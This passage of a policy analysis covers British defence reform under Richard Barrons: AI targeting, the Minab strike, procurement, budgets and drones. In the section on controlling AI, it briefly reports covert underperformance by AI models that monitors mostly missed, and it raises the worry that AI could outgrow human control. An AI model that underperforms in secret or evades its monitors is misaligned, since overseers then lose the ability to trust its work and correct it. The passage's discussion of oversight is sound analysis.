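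One American strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Newsweek says press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. By 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings. Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026) that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Cole and Wilkinson write that an algorithm reportedly identified the target and the people overseeing it failed to catch the error. They add that a United Nations fact-finding mission has "reasonable grounds to believe" that the strike was a potential war crime.

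Palantir may be right about its software, but the network could still be at fault, because Barrons's definition of it includes the databases and the people. If an old record listed the school as a military building, the software could work perfectly and still put the school on the target list. A supervisor who looked only at that record would then approve the attack.

A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, but enough staff could still check each one. Twenty-one people, each working an eight-hour shift a day, could spend ten minutes on every target, and 125 could spend an hour. A force that can afford a thousand weapons a day can afford the staff. They would also need recent evidence from outside the database and the authority to reject a target.

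### Controlling the AI

Barrons gave his fullest account of control in July 2026, when Lord Fuller asked how Britain could avoid handing its targeting to large foreign technology firms. He replied that Britain should not worry about everything, since much of the network will be standard technology that has to work with allies' systems. But he said Britain must be able to make decisions in private and run operations without its allies knowing until it chooses to tell them. He said it could put common AI tools behind a firewall or develop its own, which might be less good but good enough.

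He also gave a reason for sovereign control that he said gets less attention. He compared today's AI to the canvas-and-string aeroplanes of the First World War, when nobody foresaw the F-35 fighter. He said people should assume that AI will quite quickly outgrow their ability to keep up with it, understand it "and possibly control it", so a state needs enough control of its own to stop that happening. Lord Robertson was also worried, but thought that people who had been warned ought to be able to produce guard-rails. Lord Fuller said he could not think how anyone would draw back if AI got carried away.

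Sovereign control would solve only part of this problem. A government that runs AI on its own computers can switch it off, limit what it connects to and deny allies access. But owning the AI does not help the government understand it, and a British system could outgrow its operators' understanding as easily as an American one. The comparison with aircraft doesn't help much either, because aircraft took most of a century to develop into the F-35 and engineers understood them throughout.

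Britain is also unlikely to own everything it uses. In July 2025 Barrons told the International Relations and Defence Committee that it would be "madness" to separate Britain from American civilian research in fields such as AI and robotics. Cole and Wilkinson report anxieties in Westminster about an American "kill switch". Tinline (2026) is more hopeful, and argues in *UK's armed forces can keep control of their AI kill switch* that Britain can develop such technology without giving up its autonomy or the alliance.

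Barrons would add a second AI to check that the network's AI complies with Britain's laws and values, and to leave an audit trail. "We are going to use AI to police AI," he said, and some of these programmes are already in development.

A machine could do some of that checking well. It could block any target whose latest photograph was more than a week old, that stood too close to a school, or that no officer had signed for. A rule about old data might have prevented the Minab strike, if the reports about its cause are right. But the laws of war also forbid an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. Deciding that takes judgement, and an AI capable of it might be as hard to understand as the one it was checking. Monitors can also miss bad behaviour that a model does not reveal. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*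 (November 2026) describes a case in which the company's monitors mostly missed such behaviour. A drone with no radio link would also have to carry the checking system on board.

An audit trail would be useful even if the auditor missed things, because a good one would show what part an AI model played in a strike. Maven reportedly ran Claude, an AI model made by the American company Anthropic, at the time of the Minab strike. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June 2026 that a human makes the final decision, but he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played.

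A second AI, however well it worked, would not meet Britain's stated policy. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the Ministry of Defence called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This could mean supervising a weapon as it operates or setting limits on it beforehand. Barrons's web would clearly comply if his clever people checked each target. It might also comply if they only set the rules and left the AI to apply them. On a loose reading, even the Zaporizhzhia drone had some human involvement, because somebody chose the petrol station.

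A treaty could set a firmer standard, but none is close. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, wants a ban on autonomous weapons and says humans must make decisions over life and death (Hale, *UN Secretary General says 'Killer Robots' must be stopped*, 2026). In November 2026 a conference in Geneva failed to start negotiations on legal rules. Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", so governments agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status is not settled (Løvold, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, 2026). American opposition also helped weaken the text (CNA, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

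In Britain, Cole and Wilkinson want mandatory testing of military AI and more openness about how the forces use it. In *Britain's military AI revolution* (2026), Iain Overton of the charity Action on Armed Violence objects to the secrecy, reliance on private contractors and weak safeguards. His most practical criticism for Barrons's purposes, in *Autonomous military targeting* (2026), is that the ministry fails to record civilian harm. An audit trail can show who approved an attack and on what evidence, but without a record of civilian harm, nobody could tell the second AI which of the attacks it had passed were mistakes.

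## What he says Britain must change, and what it has done

Barrons and his fellow reviewers found that a Ministry of Defence project worth more than £20 million took about six and a half years to go from idea to signed contract. At that pace, a drone contract signed in July 2026 would have begun as an idea in January 2020, two years before Russia invaded Ukraine, and the drone would have been out of date several times over before production began.

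Barrons blames much of the delay on detailed specifications, which officials spent years writing before firms spent years competing to meet them. In July 2025 he told the International Relations and Defence Committee that the Ministry of Defence should instead tell industry how much money it has and what effect it wants, then ask what firms can do. He thinks even a big project should reach a contract in six months. He cites Ajax, the Army's troubled armoured vehicle, as a warning. By his account, the ministry made 1,000 changes to the original specification, turned one version into six and doubled the weight from 20 tonnes to 40.

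Barrons wants the people who will fight to work alongside engineers to develop the targeting web and the machines connected to it. Some experiments will fail, and he told the Industry and Regulators Committee that officials should stop treating every failure as waste, though they should still distinguish failure from incompetence. He also acknowledged that his approach makes it difficult to maintain competition. A firm that has spent a year working with an Army unit has a large advantage over any rival, and he did not say how the ministry would deal with that.

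Rupert Pearce, who runs defence buying as National Armaments Director, described a promising trial of the method in the International Relations and Defence Committee's *SDR implementation* (2026). For Project Brakestop, a cheap cruise missile, the ministry gave industry a few ideas instead of a full specification. Twenty-five companies replied, including 24 the ministry had not heard of. The ministry paid the companies for their work as it cut the field to seven and then three, and all three were on a firing range within six months. One of the winners was a Formula 1 company. A missile being tested on a range is still some way from production, but a conventional project might have spent those six months writing the specification.

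### Three speeds of buying

Barrons would buy different kinds of equipment in different ways. Nuclear submarines, warships and the next fighter aircraft will still take years, usually with one long-term industrial partner. Helicopters and armoured vehicles need careful development, but not a 30-year cycle. He would treat drones and shells almost as commodities. If the ministry has the money, it should buy what is on the market and expect to replace it soon.

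Taskforce Kindred, which turns about £3.5 billion a year of British aid to Ukraine into equipment, already works at the fastest speed. The Ukrainians bring a problem, the taskforce puts it to industry, and it buys the best solutions firms propose and delivers them quickly. Lieutenant General Anna-Lee Reilly, whose staff make about 95 per cent of the taskforce's purchases, told the International Relations and Defence Committee that the same teams also buy for the British forces. She said they may work at "breakneck speed" for Ukraine one day and much more slowly for Britain the next, because of spending controls and process. This supports Barrons's diagnosis, since the staff can clearly work faster.

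Submarines aside, Barrons argues against copying Kindred in peacetime, as he does against stockpiling, because NATO does not use up what it buys. Reilly added safety as a reason, since a country at war will accept equipment that the ministry would spend a long time checking before giving it to British troops. The front line also shows quickly whether a purchase works, and no British exercise can test it as harshly.

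The ministry has made some progress. Commercial X, a small buying team that Pearce said was told the rules did not apply, can sign digital contracts worth up to £50 million. By June 2026 it had signed about 940 contracts, taking an average of 54 days each. Tom Redman, who runs the British drone maker Evolve Dynamics, told the Industry and Regulators Committee that the team is faster. One of his contracts took 12 to 18 months by the usual route, while one for a similar sum took three to four months through Commercial X.

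But Pearce's colleagues did not say how many of the 940 contracts were worth more than £20 million, so the average does not show that bigger projects have sped up. The ministry's general target is to cut the time to contract by two-thirds, which would reduce six and a half years to 26 months, more than four times what Barrons wants.

Pearce also defended the ministry's record, saying that 45 per cent of its 60 or so largest projects were on time and on budget, against 8.5 per cent of very large projects across industry. But in the Ministry of Defence's *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026), ministers write that they inherited 49 major projects, of which 47 were late or over budget, which leaves 4 per cent on time and on budget. The figures may describe different dates or measure delays against different original plans, but they give Parliament very different accounts of how much needs fixing.

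### Small firms and the wait for orders

Barrons says most of the new ideas in AI and drone swarms come from small companies, and that many of these companies suffered while waiting for the investment plan. They read the review, saw that their products fitted it and then learned that a contract might be four years away. Some found money in America, and others went to Germany or Poland.

Reaction Engines, the company Barrons named to both committees in July 2026, is a poor example of the effects of the delay he was criticising. It was developing engines for hypersonic flight and went out of business in autumn 2024. The review came out in June 2025, so the company cannot have failed while waiting for the plan that followed it. Its collapse may reflect how Britain funds young defence companies.

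The firms that appeared before the Lords in June offer better evidence. Jon Parker of the drone company Flyby Technology said his firm joined a purchasing scheme advertised at £90 million, then learned that it had no money. Graham Booth of the software company 2iC said that, at the last count he had heard, 28 people could refuse to sign off a contract. He also said the ministry's direct spending with small firms had fallen in each of the last three years of published figures. Those figures end in 2024-25, before the review, so they don't show whether the ministry's reforms are working. The ministry wants to spend £2.5 billion more with small firms by May 2028. Its new Office for Small Business Growth, which is supposed to help those firms deal with the ministry, had four staff, and Booth said it had "zero chance of success" in that form.

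Redman's most practical complaint was that the ministry usually pays most of a contract on delivery, while his suppliers want money up front. When he had four ministry contracts at once, the most a lender would advance against his invoices was £100,000, because all four had the same customer. Investors had to cover the rest. Paying in stages, as Commercial X has sometimes agreed to do, would help a firm like his without raising the total price.

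### Ready by 2035 for a war in 2030

Barrons's biggest complaint is about timing. He told the Defence Committee that the review would bring British forces to "a minimal place by about 2035", while the Prime Minister was saying that Russia could attack NATO by 2030. The ministry accepts 2030 as a planning assumption. Pearce said officials had thought they had ten years and now thought they might have five. The investment plan cites a NATO warning that Russia could be ready to use force against the alliance by the end of the decade. Russia could be ready to attack without intending to, but Britain cannot wait for proof of intent because its forces take years to build.

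Baroness Blackstone, a Labour peer, asked Pearce whether it was a mistake to rush changes that might need seven or eight years. He replied that there was no time to do otherwise. Her question applies to Barrons too, because more money alone would not train engineers or change how 27,000 people in the buying organisation work.

The government published the plan on 30 June 2026. It covers £298 billion of defence spending over four years, and the parts closest to Barrons's argument account for a small share of that spending.

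| Area | Planned over four years | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and munitions | £11.1 billion | 3.7% |
| Uncrewed and autonomous systems | Over £5 billion | 1.7% |
| Digital targeting web | £1.8 billion | 0.6% |
| UK Defence Innovation, which funds new technology | £1.6 billion | 0.5% |
| Air and missile defence of Britain and its overseas bases | £790 million | 0.3% |

Small drones will get only part of the £5 billion. The Navy's uncrewed vessels will get £1.5 billion, and the Ministry of Defence's *Defence Investment Plan oral statement* also lists ground vehicles and fighter jets. The Army will get £1.6 billion for drones and Asgard, its AI targeting project.

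When he questioned Barrons, the MP Mike Martin put the web's budget much higher, at £7.5 billion before 2030 and £17 billion afterwards, which was not yet funded. According to Dods Political Intelligence's *The Defence Investment Plan*, the £7.5 billion also pays for the Digital Backbone, the data network on which the web will run. The £17 billion is even less firm, because the Ministry of Defence has deliberately left its spending for 2030 to 2035 unallocated so that it can respond to new threats and technology. Rozouvan (2026) reports in *UK DIP 2026* that the web's own £1.8 billion is new money. It may come on top of the more than £1 billion that the ministry announced in 2025.

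Barrons did not mind that the plan was vague about the web. He said that if officials were sure now how to spend the money, they would be wrong. But he would have moved faster on the web and spent more on attritable drones.

The gap is widest in air defence. Barrons estimates that even a basic missile shield over Britain would cost £80 billion over ten years, or £8 billion a year. The plan provides about £200 million a year, a fortieth of that, for radars, command systems and short-range defences against drones. Even if the true cost were half his rough estimate, the plan would provide only about a twentieth of it.

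He judged the plan "way better" than earlier equipment plans and headed in the right direction, but too slow. He overstated the case when he told peers that defence would go backwards for two years because there was no new money. The ministry says its budget will grow in real terms in every year of this Parliament. He may have meant that rising costs and existing commitments would absorb the increase, which is plausible, since Pearce described cost increases in everything from pay to raw materials.

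### Whether the review was affordable

MPs pointed out that Barrons had helped to write the plan he was now calling too slow. Alex Baker reminded him that he had told the committee the plan was costed, and said he could not call it the right plan while also saying there was too little money. He answered that it was costed for delivery over ten years, but that the state of the world meant it was now needed sooner.

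The record mostly supports him. In July 2025 he told peers that everything in the review could be done if defence spending rose to 2.5 per cent of GDP from 2027 and 3 per cent by 2034, and that going faster would need more money sooner. But he told MPs that by August 2025, two months after publication, officials had found a gap of about £24 billion over the first four years. Some of the gap came from new commitments and from work they had brought forward because of the 2030 date. He said it was no surprise, since the reviewers knew that little new money would arrive in this Parliament. If so, "affordable over ten years" was true but left out what ministers most needed to know, that the plan was underfunded in its early years.

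Barrons told MPs he would find public money by cutting welfare. Baroness Blackstone had challenged that idea a year earlier, saying many people would see huge costs in spending 5 per cent of GDP on defence when a third of children were living in poverty. She asked what the forces could do without. Barrons replied that after 35 years of cuts there was nothing small left to give up. Without the money, he said, Britain would have to stop offering NATO one of the nuclear deterrent, the Army, the Navy or the Air Force.

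He also argued that deterrence is cheaper than war, because a country at war spends at least a quarter of its GDP on fighting. Raising defence spending from 2.7 to 3.5 per cent of GDP costs an extra 0.8 per cent of GDP a year. If a war lasted four years and took a quarter of GDP each year, the increase would pay for itself by cutting the yearly chance of war by 0.8 percentage points, even before counting deaths and destruction. Barrons didn't estimate how much the extra spending would reduce the risk, so his comparison shows that preventing a war is worth a lot, but not that this increase would prevent one. It also doesn't settle who should pay, which was Blackstone's point.

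### Borrowing from the City

He would prefer to fund these changes with private capital. He says the City of London could find £50 billion for defence over four years, starting with infrastructure and logistics, where he puts the shortfall at £60 billion to £80 billion. Investors would form companies to rebuild bases or run supply depots, take the risk of delays and charge the ministry over time. He promises that this would not repeat the private finance initiative, under which firms built hospitals and barracks and taxpayers paid for them over decades, often at high cost. The plan would need new Treasury rules; he considers Britain's current ones the most restrictive in Europe. He co-chairs the defence group of TheCityUK, which represents the industry that would earn the returns on these investments.

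Private capital would bring the work forward, but the ministry would still have to pay for it. If investors lent £50 billion for 25 years at 7 per cent, the ministry would pay them about £4.3 billion a year, compared with £3.5 billion if the government borrowed the same sum at 5 per cent. To cost taxpayers no more, the private companies would have to do the work for about 17 per cent less. They might manage that on crumbling airfields and housing, which the ministry has maintained badly. They would find it harder on weapons, where the ministry is the main customer and keeps changing what it needs.

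Pearce also favours private investment and says investors want to provide it. When his organisation presented ten young companies to venture capitalists, 150 venture capital firms came and all ten companies got funding. Redman's trouble with his invoices suggests that investors are more willing to back a promising company than lenders are to finance its orders.

Closer ties with industry and investors also worry some peers. Baroness Hayter, who chairs the Industry and Regulators Committee, cited evidence calling for stronger democratic oversight and more transparent buying, and asked how Britain would avoid the misuse of public funds. Lord Robertson answered instead of Barrons. He pointed to the National Audit Office and the parliamentary committees, and thought there might already be too much scrutiny. But Barrons's reforms would make auditing harder, because auditors can check a vehicle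 against a specification but need another measure to judge whether the ministry got the effect it paid for.

### After Healey's resignation

John Healey, the Defence Secretary who had commissioned the review with the Prime Minister, resigned in June 2026 because he thought the government was offering much less money than defence needed. His successor, Dan Jarvis, published the plan within weeks, with £15 billion more over four years than the government had previously agreed. The Defence Committee's chair, Tanmanjeet Singh Dhesi, said more than £10 billion of that depended on efficiency savings and almost £5 billion on future Budgets. Robertson reckoned that only about £11 billion was new.

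Keir Starmer's government has since ended, and the official page for the Ministry of Defence's *The Defence Investment Plan* now labels it as that government's work. In July, Robertson expected Andy Burnham to become Prime Minister within days. He quoted a newspaper article in which Burnham supported rebuilding Britain's "hard power" and wanted more scrutiny of how defence spends its money. The plan leaves the hardest decision to the next spending review, which is due to set out how Britain will reach defence spending of 3 per cent of GDP in the next Parliament.

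British drone output has grown, mostly to supply Ukraine. Pearce said in June that Britain had gone from nowhere to fourth in the world in making and developing drones, though he gave no figures. He also said Britain would send Ukraine 120,000 drones over the coming year, most of them made in the UK. Ukraine reportedly uses 9,000 a day, so they would last about 13 days. Baroness Fraser, another peer, understood that Britain had bought only 3,000 for itself since 2024. Even if Britain is fourth, it could be far behind Ukraine, Russia and China, so Al Carns's warning in November that the country was falling dangerously behind may still hold.

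Many of those British drones also depend on foreign parts. Redman said most critical components in uncrewed aircraft rely on Chinese technology. A Chinese thermal camera costs £500 to £600, against about £3,000 for a Western one. When firms ask whether they may use Chinese parts in a British bid, the ministry usually tells them it isn't forbidden. Redman's American camera supplier fell as much as six months behind this year because of a surge in American orders. He thinks British parts could compete on price if the ministry ordered at least 1,000 drones a month, and probably closer to 10,000, for a year or more. The order for Ukraine averages 10,000 a month, but several manufacturers share it and make different types of aircraft, so few parts are likely to reach that volume.

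The government promised a minimum working version of the targeting web in 2026 and the full web in 2027. Barrons told peers in 2025 that the reviewers had set such dates to speed up the work, knowing that the technology already existed. Soldiers used an early form of the web in an exercise in May 2026, according to Rozouvan. In November Noah Sylvia concluded in RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web* that the project had strong foundations but still some gaps. He urged the ministry to publish the technical standards that firms need to connect their equipment, give the web's leaders more authority over budgets and test the web on a realistic scale. By 5 December the ministry did not appear to have announced that the minimum version was ready.

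In July Barrons gave the ministry's senior leaders a year to show signs that they were reorganising. If they did not, he said, Britain had the wrong leaders. The ministry has promised Parliament its first progress report on the plan by July 2027.
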